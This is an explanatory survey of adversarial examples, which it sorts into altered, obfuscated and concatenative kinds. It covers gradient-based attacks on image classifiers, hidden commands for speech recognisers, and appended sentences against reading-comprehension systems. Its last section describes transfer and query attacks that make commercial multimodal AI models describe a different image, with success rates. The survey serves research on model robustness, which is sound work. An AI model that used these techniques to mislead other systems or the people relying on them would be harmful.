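# Altered, obfuscated and concatenative adversarial examples: three kinds of input that make learned classifiers fail

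## What is an adversarial example, and what are the three kinds?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda with a faint, computed pattern added to it. The model classifies the image as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. Sounds and text can also be adversarial examples. A loudspeaker can play a sound that bystanders take for static but a phone transcribes as a spoken command. Adding one sentence to the end of an encyclopaedia paragraph can lead a question-answering program to give a wrong name, even though the paragraph still contains the right one.

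The panda is an altered example, an ordinary sample changed so slightly that its correct answer stays the same but the model's answer changes. The sound is an obfuscated example, an input that people find unreadable or take for noise but to which the model gives a definite response. The paragraph is a concatenative example, an ordinary sample left intact with distracting or misleading content added.

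### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A learned classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples that people have labelled, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The trained model computes a score for every label, usually turns the scores into probabilities, and returns the highest-scoring label. Each possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, where a feature is a single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the border where two regions meet and their labels' scores tie is called a decision boundary.

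Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's output fits the correct label. To do this, it uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

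In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, sometimes a limited number of times. Hiding the gradient does not prevent attacks, and OpenAI uses a thought experiment to show why. If a model reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", an attacker can see how a tiny change to the picture shifts those figures and use that as a guide. If the model reports only "airplane", the attacker loses that guide, but the model still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before. The attacker can also train a substitute model on the labels that the hidden model returns and use the substitute's gradients to make pictures that very often fool the original too.

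Attacks also differ in their aim. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that targeted attacks are strictly harder to carry out and easier to defend against. They also consider a targeted success better evidence, because ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has so many closely related classes that an untargeted attack may succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman.

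A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The three kinds of adversarial example differ in what the attacker may change. Each kind includes both white-box and black-box attacks, and both targeted and untargeted ones.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as an adversarial example. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) notes that the definition varies from paper to paper and quotes eleven versions. Most of the disagreement is over which of two definitions to use.

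On the broad definition, given in OpenAI's post, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt this wording because it emphasizes that an adversary supplied the input, rather than any special property of the input itself. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition does not require the attacker's work to be imperceptible, and does not equate a mistake with a departure from human judgement. They wanted to find out whether adversarial images can mislead people, which either requirement would have ruled out by definition. Their illustration is the task of telling whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer that a person in a hurry may well not give.

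On the narrow definition, an adversarial example is a sample the model handles correctly, changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term this way, as does *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which describes input data "modified very slightly". In the formal version given by Athalye and colleagues, x′ is an adversarial example for an image x if the distance D(x, x′) is small and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. The difference between x′ and x is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation a study allows is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). Two common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single feature, and ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 on a scale where pixel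 values run from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256.

The narrow definition is still in use: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with it. Gilmer and colleagues trace its use to the discovery that started the field's boom, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a tiny change in pixel values could flip the label of a correctly classified photograph. Under this definition, altered examples are the only kind, so images that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labels with high confidence need another name. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called them "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and a later survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), accordingly treats fooling examples as an "orthogonal concept".

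One advantage of the narrow definition is that it makes errors easy to count. If the change is small enough, the altered input keeps the original's correct label, so nobody has to label it again. Elsayed and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. A field of static has no correct label, so it is less obvious what would count as a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues sensibly suggest that when an input belongs to none of a model's classes, the model should give every class a probability near zero or, if the probabilities must add up to one, spread them almost evenly. A confident answer then counts as a mistake. With that addition, the broad definition covers all three kinds and is the one to use for comparing them.

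### One problem, three sets of acceptable inputs

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, define the attacker's task in a way that covers every case. Given a classifier f, a desired output y and a set A of acceptable inputs, the attacker must find an x in A such that f(x) = y. In an untargeted attack, f(x) can be anything but the correct answer.

The problem is interesting almost entirely because of the restrictions on A, the set of allowed inputs. In their study, f was a speech recogniser and y was the text of a command. If A had contained every possible sound, the problem would have been trivial, because the attacker could say the command aloud. They restricted A to sounds that a human would not recognise as speech, which made this an attack.

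If A is chosen carelessly, an attack can count as a success even though the model made no mistake. Henderson and colleagues describe an attack on a translation program whose goal was to make certain German words for a sitting dog appear in the output. The attack rewrote a sentence about a toddler so that it was about a dog, and the program produced the desired y by translating the new sentence correctly.

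Each of the three kinds is a different choice of A. Write x₀ for an ordinary sample.

- For altered examples, A is the set of all x with D(x, x₀) ≤ ε, where ε is small enough that the correct answer for x₀ still holds.
- For obfuscated examples, A is the set of all x that people cannot read or take for noise.
- For concatenative examples, A is the set of all x₀ + s, where s is added content that leaves the correct answer for x₀ unchanged.

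Altered examples are the only kind a computer can check without human help, by measuring a distance. The distance stands in for a judgement about meaning, but once a study has fixed the limit ε, nobody needs to make that judgement again. For the other two kinds, a person has to listen or read. Carlini and colleagues paid online workers to transcribe their sounds. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, paid online workers to remove added sentences that were ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. This difference in cost is probably much of the reason small perturbations are a popular research subject.

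In practice three tests are enough to place most examples.

| Test | Altered | Obfuscated | Concatenative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an original sample? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Can a person read the result? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the original content intact? | In meaning, though not in exact values | No, or there was none | Yes, unchanged |

Other work makes similar distinctions. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, divides attack algorithms into two broad classes, one of which consists of attacks that modify a real input. Henderson and colleagues have to treat inputs generated from scratch separately, because their measure compares an example with its original. Since these inputs have no original, they suggest comparing them with the nearest known samples. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they start with and what they must preserve. Under the strictest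 rule, the attacker receives a sample and may make only changes that nobody can detect. A looser rule allows any change that preserves the content. Still looser rules allow any input that would not arouse suspicion, or any input that carries a required payload, and the loosest category has no constraints. Altered examples fall under the strictest rule, and concatenative examples fall under the rule about preserving content. Obfuscated examples have no category of their own in this scheme, because an unintelligible noise preserves nothing and may well arouse suspicion, and the attacker needs only that nobody understands it.

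Whether an example is obfuscated depends on what a reader or listener can understand, so the original-sample test can't decide it by itself. In their black-box attack, Carlini and colleagues degraded a normal spoken command until listeners could no longer understand it. Their white-box attack had the same aim but built the sound from the target phrase, with no recording to start from. The reader's understanding also matters for the concatenative kind, where the original material must stay readable but the addition may be gibberish, as some of Jia and Liang's word sequences were.

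### A linear classifier that fails in all three ways

The simplest learned classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sign of the score determines which of the two labels the classifier assigns, and the decision boundary is where the score is zero. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so an attacker who knows the weights can tell, without searching, how changing each input feature will change the score.

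Suppose the input is a small grey image with 1,000 pixels, each between -0.5 (black) and +0.5 (white), and every weight is either +0.1 or -0.1, in no visible order. The image has a score of +1. If we darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the 1,000 changes together lower it by 2. The result, called an altered example, has a score of -1 and the opposite label, although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range.

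The direction of the change matters far more than its size. If the attacker had chosen at random whether to darken or brighten each pixel, the effects would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n features, weights of average size m and a change of ε per feature, an attacker can move the score by ε × m × n. Because the budget ε limits each feature separately, the possible effect grows with the number of features. An image with 100,000 pixels and weights of the same size would need a change of only 0.0002 per pixel to move the score by 2.

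To build an obfuscated example, we discard the original image and make every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black. Each pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the score is 50. The picture looks like static because the signs of the weights follow no visible order. Ordinary static of the same contrast would typically score about 1.6, positive or negative. The score measures only how well an input lines up with the weights, not whether it resembles the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that linear models in general give their most extreme outputs far from the training data.

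The concatenative kind is easiest to see with words. Suppose each feature is the number of times a certain word occurs in a film review, and a positive score means that the reviewer liked the film. A warm review scores +3. Somebody then adds a line about the villain containing seven words such as "cruel" and "dismal", each with a weight of -0.5, and the score drops by 3.5 to -0.5. The original words are all still there and still contribute +3, and any reader can tell that the reviewer liked the film. But the classifier only adds up the weights, so it cannot set aside the words that are not about the film's quality. A budget of 0.02 per feature would be meaningless here, because a word count cannot change by less than one.

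A modern neural network is not a linear classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the same arithmetic can still make it fail, because designers keep networks nearly linear to make them easy to train. Their argument covers altered examples and noise. For misleading text, the toy model shows only that such a failure is possible, and a network that reads whole sentences may fail for other reasons.

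### Where the names come from

The three labels were introduced separately. Carlini and colleagues called their sounds "obfuscated commands" and credited Tavish Vaidya and colleagues with the earlier attack on which they built. Slides for the work describe the sounds as "noise to humans, but speech to devices", which also works as a short definition of the obfuscated kind. Obfuscated images are usually called "fooling images", a term from Nguyen and colleagues, though Goodfellow and colleagues prefer the older expression "rubbish class". "Obfuscated gradients" is an unrelated term that Athalye and colleagues use for a property of certain defences, whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient.

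The term "concatenative" comes from Jia and Liang's phrase "concatenative adversaries". An example in their task consists of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. The adversary adds a sentence s to the end of the paragraph, turning (p, q, a) into (p + s, q, a), and the result is valid only if s does not contradict a. Jia and Liang added sentences because the textual counterpart of an invisible change to an image would be a paraphrase, and reliable paraphrases are hard to produce automatically because most edits to a sentence change what it means. They also thought that altered images exploit oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, while added sentences exploit overstability, in which a model fails to respond to a difference that does change the meaning. "Altered" is a plain word for what most papers call a perturbed example, or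 simply an adversarial one.

The most similar division to this one is for images, by Shen, Chen and Wang (2020) in *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences*. They separate the types by how much of the image the attacker may change. For imperceptible examples, the attacker may change the whole image by a limited amount. For unrecognisable examples, the change may be of any size, provided that people cannot recognise the result. For adversarial patches, the attacker may change only one confined region.

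Imperceptible examples correspond to altered ones, and unrecognisable examples to obfuscated ones. Patches don't fit the concatenative kind well, because a patch hides what was underneath it, whereas an appended sentence leaves the original paragraph intact. Shen and colleagues also write that in all their types the model classifies the original image correctly. That cannot be right for fooling images in general, since Nguyen and colleagues evolved some of theirs from random pixels. But Shen and colleagues do require that the attacker not change the facts, a condition that both altered and concatenative examples need. For example, a few extra pixels can turn a printed F into an E, and a model that then classifies it as an E is correct.

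## How can a small change to an image or a recording change what a model reports?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little a picture has to change before a classifier gives it a wrong label of the experimenter's choosing. Write x for the picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier, l for the chosen label and r for the change. They wanted to

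minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network. They settled for minimising a weighted sum of two quantities, the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weight at which the label just flipped. The method worked on every network and every sample they tried. Randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly all became "ostrich" after an average change of less than two steps out of 255.

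Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, a network misclassified every altered digit after an average change of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network classified 51% of them correctly.

The altered digits also fooled networks they had not been made for, including networks trained on different data. This is called transfer, and its rate ranged from 2% to 87% between pairs of digit classifiers. One two-layer network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool a larger network, but random noise larger than those alterations caused it no errors.

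### How small is small?

Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most harmful change of that size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget.

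The changes a budget allows depend on how distance is measured. Computers usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture may also change by up to 8. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 values. If all of them change by the full 8 steps, the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the ℓ2 distance is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

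Turning one black pixel white in a grey-scale picture gives an ℓ∞ distance and an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore forbids this change but permits a faint pattern over the whole picture. An ℓ2 budget of 1 permits the one-pixel change but forbids the pattern when every pixel changes by the full 8/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use a third distance, ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels, however much each one changes. They add that no distance in this family matches human perception perfectly.

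A budget can also be so large that a model's failures should not count as mistakes. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle.

### One step, many steps, and the smallest step

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient:

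x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker can discard the gradient's size because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel's change separately, so moving a pixel with little influence by less than ε would not allow the others to move further.

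For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging change possible, as in the worked example with the grey image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits without difficulty, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For the panda image, an ε of only 0.007 was enough.

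A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the length of a step, and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, both out of 255. A pixel pushed the same way every time would move 14 without the projection, which stops it at 8. The extra distance lets a pixel reverse direction if the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues also started from a random point within the budget instead of from the picture itself.

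Such a climb may not end at the highest loss, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the climb 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

Attacks that take more steps cause more errors, even in a network trained to resist them. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, classified 56.1% of the pictures correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Any figure for a model's resistance is therefore an upper limit, and a weak attack makes the model look more resistant than it is.

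Carlini and Wagner went back to the original question of the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z's are logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The difference inside g is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. When κ is zero, g reaches zero once the target's score matches the highest other score, and from then on the attack only shrinks the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ.

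Most earlier attacks used the ordinary training loss in place of g, but it was among the worst of the seven functions that Carlini and Wagner compared. When a network is confident, its probabilities barely change when the input does. The average gradient of that loss was about one millionth near an ordinary picture and about one half near the altered one. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and distance then has little effect on the search. The best function gave changes about three times smaller than the worst.

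The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. A binary search finds the smallest c that works. The attack then rounds the pixels to whole numbers because an image file cannot store fractions.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image tested, in three collections, and the ℓ0 and ℓ2 versions needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods did. The gap between taking one step and taking many was clearest on ImageNet photographs, where the fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target label 2% of the time and its repeated version 99% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack succeeded every time, with an average budget of 0.006, or about 1.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value was enough to give a photograph any chosen label.

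Both methods are still standard tools. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, used them on a program that rates how visible faint objects are in CT scans of a plastic test body, which helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. The one-step method changed the visibility rating in up to 75% of cases, with changes that people could not see. It changed the reported position of the object less often, in about 25% of cases for small changes to the scan and 42% for moderate ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded about half the time on both tasks. It did better than the one-step method on position, as usual, but fell short of that method's best result on the visibility rating. That may be because the program gives the rating as one continuous score, which the researchers had to convert into class scores for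 the attack.

### From a picture to a sentence

Effective attacks on speech recognisers took longer to develop than attacks on image classifiers. A speech recogniser can return an enormous number of possible sentences, and an attacker gains nothing by making it write "sentense" for "sentence". Before 2018, the best targeted method could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that limit for Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser.

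A recording reaches DeepSpeech as a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second. A fixed calculation, feature extraction, splits the waveform into 50 frames per second and computes each frame's energy at different pitches. The network then processes the frames in order, carrying information forward from one to the next. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, a space and a "blank". The attacker can change only the waveform, so the gradient has to pass back through feature extraction, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

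The letters still have to become a sentence, and nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. DeepSpeech merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Writing a blank as a dash, the three-frame sequences "aab", "abb", "-ab", "a-b" and "ab-" all come out as "ab". Each of them is an alignment of "ab". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments, where the probability of one alignment is the product of its frame-by-frame probabilities:

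Pr(phrase) = Σ over alignments Π over frames Pr(that frame's character)

loss = −log Pr(phrase)

This is the CTC loss (for connectionist temporal classification), which DeepSpeech's designers used to train it. The number of alignments is astronomical for a real sentence, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them. That gives the attacker one number to push down for the whole target phrase t:

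minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with δ at least a set number of decibels quieter than x

Whenever the search finds a solution, the attacker lowers the permitted loudness of the change and continues until no solution remains. The search adjusts the whole recording at once, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance where each letter should go.

Carlini and Wagner altered 100 recordings, aiming for ten different wrong transcriptions of each. They counted an attempt as a success only if the transcription matched the target phrase letter for letter, and every attempt succeeded. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Its peak amplitude was about 2.8% of the recording's. The square of that is less than a thousandth, which is probably why they say the two recordings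 are over 99.9% similar. But the difference ranged from 15 to 45 decibels in 95% of cases, and at 15 decibels the perturbation's peak is almost a fifth of the recording's. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

The attack also worked at the highest rate DeepSpeech can produce, one character per frame or 50 per second, so a short clip could be transcribed as a long text. This needed a louder perturbation, at −18 decibels on average. A perturbation of about −20 decibels could make DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as arbitrary sentences. Making it transcribe nothing from speech was easiest, and took less than −45 decibels. This helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can use the sounds that help and make DeepSpeech ignore the rest.

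A second version of the attack made the perturbation even quieter. If DeepSpeech already transcribes a recording as "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change, but minimizing the CTC loss also keeps making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner therefore kept the alignment from their first attack and stopped optimizing any letter that was already the most likely one in its frame. The perturbation's average loudness fell to −38 decibels, but the attack was reliable only when DeepSpeech took the most likely character in each frame. When DeepSpeech compared several alignments before choosing, the transcription was often close to the target but not exact.

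### Below the threshold of hearing, and across a room

Loudness is only a rough guide to what people notice in a sound. A loud tone at 1 kHz makes quieter tones at nearby pitches inaudible, as *Dompteur* (2021) explains, and after a loud sound the ear takes a moment to recover. MP3 compression uses these effects, called masking, to discard sounds that nobody would hear. An attacker can put the perturbation where it will be masked. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) describes an attack that computes the hearing threshold for each part of a recording and uses it to reduce the noise that people can perceive. In a two-part test, listeners transcribed the altered recordings and rated their quality, which was much better than when the attack didn't use these thresholds. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for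 Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes an attack that also uses masking. It had 100% success on full target sentences, and a study with listeners confirmed that the changes were imperceptible.

These successes depended on feeding the sound file straight into the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when they were played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, or when even slight random noise was added to the file. They could build examples that survived such noise by making the added change about 10 decibels louder, or MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. Surviving playback in a room is harder because the microphone picks up the original sound along with many delayed, weaker copies reflected from the walls. Engineers describe this pattern by the room's impulse response, which is the sound that reaches the microphone when a single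 click is played.

Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, built the impulse response into an attack designed for playback, so that the search works on the sound as it would arrive at the microphone. The 2019 masking study did something similar with randomly simulated rooms. Its examples worked in the simulations but not fully over the air. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported minimal success in a real office. The researchers tried training on rooms more like the office as one remedy, and they suspected that the loudspeaker and microphone themselves had altered the sound.

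Part of the difficulty is that quieter perturbations succeed less often. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) reports results for programs that identify who is speaking, which is easier to change than a full transcribed sentence. One fixed perturbation made the program name a chosen person 99.95% of the time at about −19 decibels, 98.4% at −23 and 83.8% at −34. An attack played aloud in a room has only a narrow range of volumes at which it is inaudible but still loud enough to work.

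### Why are small changes enough?

Szegedy and colleagues described altered examples as "pockets", improbable spots that random sampling would rarely hit. They were later compared to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a number picked at random is almost never rational. Two findings count against this picture. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked a digit classifier's output as they moved an input along one gradient-sign direction, and found a long, unbroken stretch of wrong answers. Transfer between networks is also hard to explain if each network has its own scattered faults, because those faults would have no reason to be in the same places.

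Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed local linearity, meaning that near an ordinary input, a network behaves much like the linear classifier described earlier. The success of their one-step method is evidence for this, since the method would work poorly if the loss curved sharply. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found further evidence in tests on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from an ordinary image to its altered version, the target label's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

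The linear account also predicts that different networks should make the same mistakes, because all of them would resemble the one linear classifier that suits the task. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

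Measurements contradict the strict form of the linear hypothesis. Many networks divide their input space into pieces and are exactly linear within each one. If the hypothesis were literally true, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces that a straight path crosses. The two images lay in different pieces, and the path in the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

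That conclusion seems too strong. A path can cross many pieces and still be nearly straight if the slope changes little from one to the next, and Carlini and Wagner measured a nearly straight path. The count does rule out exact linearity, but many small changes can add up without it.

Speech is a better counterexample. Against DeepSpeech, a step in the gradient-sign direction lowered the loss quickly at first, but the loss soon levelled off far above the value needed for the target phrase. The iterative attack reached that value by finding a different direction. Carlini and Wagner (2018) attribute the single step's failure to the feature extraction and the many steps through which the network carries information. A single step could still spoil a transcription, so approximate linearity may be enough to cause some error but not a chosen one.

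Another explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people use it. If a faint texture is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs, a classifier can use it to tell them apart, and a faint perturbation can then replace it with the texture of the other class. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which compares the competing explanations, describes such features as predictive but non-robust. On this view, the classifier has learned something true about the data, and the change looks meaningless only to people. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on the same task would learn the same patterns.

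In the CT study, Balli and colleagues compared scans before and after successful attacks and found that most overall image statistics stayed the same, while certain measures of texture shifted consistently. This is weak evidence for this account at best, since any perturbation that works has to change something. The account also fits well with local linearity, because the account describes where a network's weights come from and local linearity describes how small changes add up once those weights are set.

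Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that no special property of networks is needed at all. Classifiers make occasional mistakes on noisy pictures, and in a space with thousands of dimensions even rare mistakes in noise imply that an error lies very close by. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and random noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ. The distance d from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

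d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but it does determine how far the noise moves the picture, which is typically σ√n for n values. With three values that is 0.17, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture it is 5.54. A classifier that fails on one in a hundred noisy pictures at distance 5.54 therefore has an error more than twenty times closer, in one particular direction that random noise almost never takes.

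Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. They measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. One classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so the prediction for one label is a poor guide to the distance for others.

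They also apply a theorem which shows that, for a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from typical noisy pictures. The errors can therefore be pushed far away only if the classifier makes almost no mistakes in noise. This is the most quantitative of the three explanations, and it accounts well for the distances. But it takes the mistakes in noise as given, so the other two are still needed to explain why a classifier makes them in directions that people find meaningless.

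### Models that see and hear

Current multimodal models accept pictures or sound along with text and reply in free text. An attacker usually alters a picture of one scene so that the model describes another. Nobody outside the company can compute a commercial model's gradients, so most attacks on these models rely on transfer. The attacker computes the perturbation using open image encoders, which are programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. The perturbation moves the list for the original picture towards the list for a target picture, and the attacker hopes that the commercial model shares enough with the open encoders to be misled too. The match is often poor, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the lower success of direct transfer on closed commercial models to this larger gap between them and the open encoders.

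M-Attack, the strongest earlier method, compares random crops of the two pictures at every step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report one weakness of this approach in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Two crops that shared 60% of their area gave nearly unrelated gradients, with a similarity below 0.1. Many current encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop slightly changes what falls into each patch. Averaging the gradients from several crops keeps the part they have in common. With this and other refinements, the attack's success rate rose from 40% to 61% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

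In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack succeeds when the model describes the content of a target image instead of the original's. Their method covers parts of a picture to find where a model's description is easiest to shift, then concentrates the perturbation there. The 97% rate required a limited number of queries to the model under attack. When they probed an open model and didn't query the commercial one until the final test, the best rate was 93%. They reported the size of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a typical change of less than about 8 steps out of 255.

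Other studies allow larger changes. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) allows up to 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, which means a pixel value of 120 can change to anything from 88 to 152. Starting with a transferred image and refining it using the model's own answers worked better than transfer or queries alone. Running every variant of the attack and keeping the best result gave the highest success rates, because queries sometimes worked better without a transferred image. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta, transfer alone succeeded 57.9% of the time, queries alone 26.3%, and the two together 71.9%. On GPT-5 mini, the method raised success from 70.1% to 79.0%.

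These figures don't support a ranking of models. The 2025 study found that transferred images worked well on OpenAI's models and poorly on Anthropic's, and suggested that OpenAI's image encoder resembles the open ones. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models with a different attack and found Claude by far the easier target.

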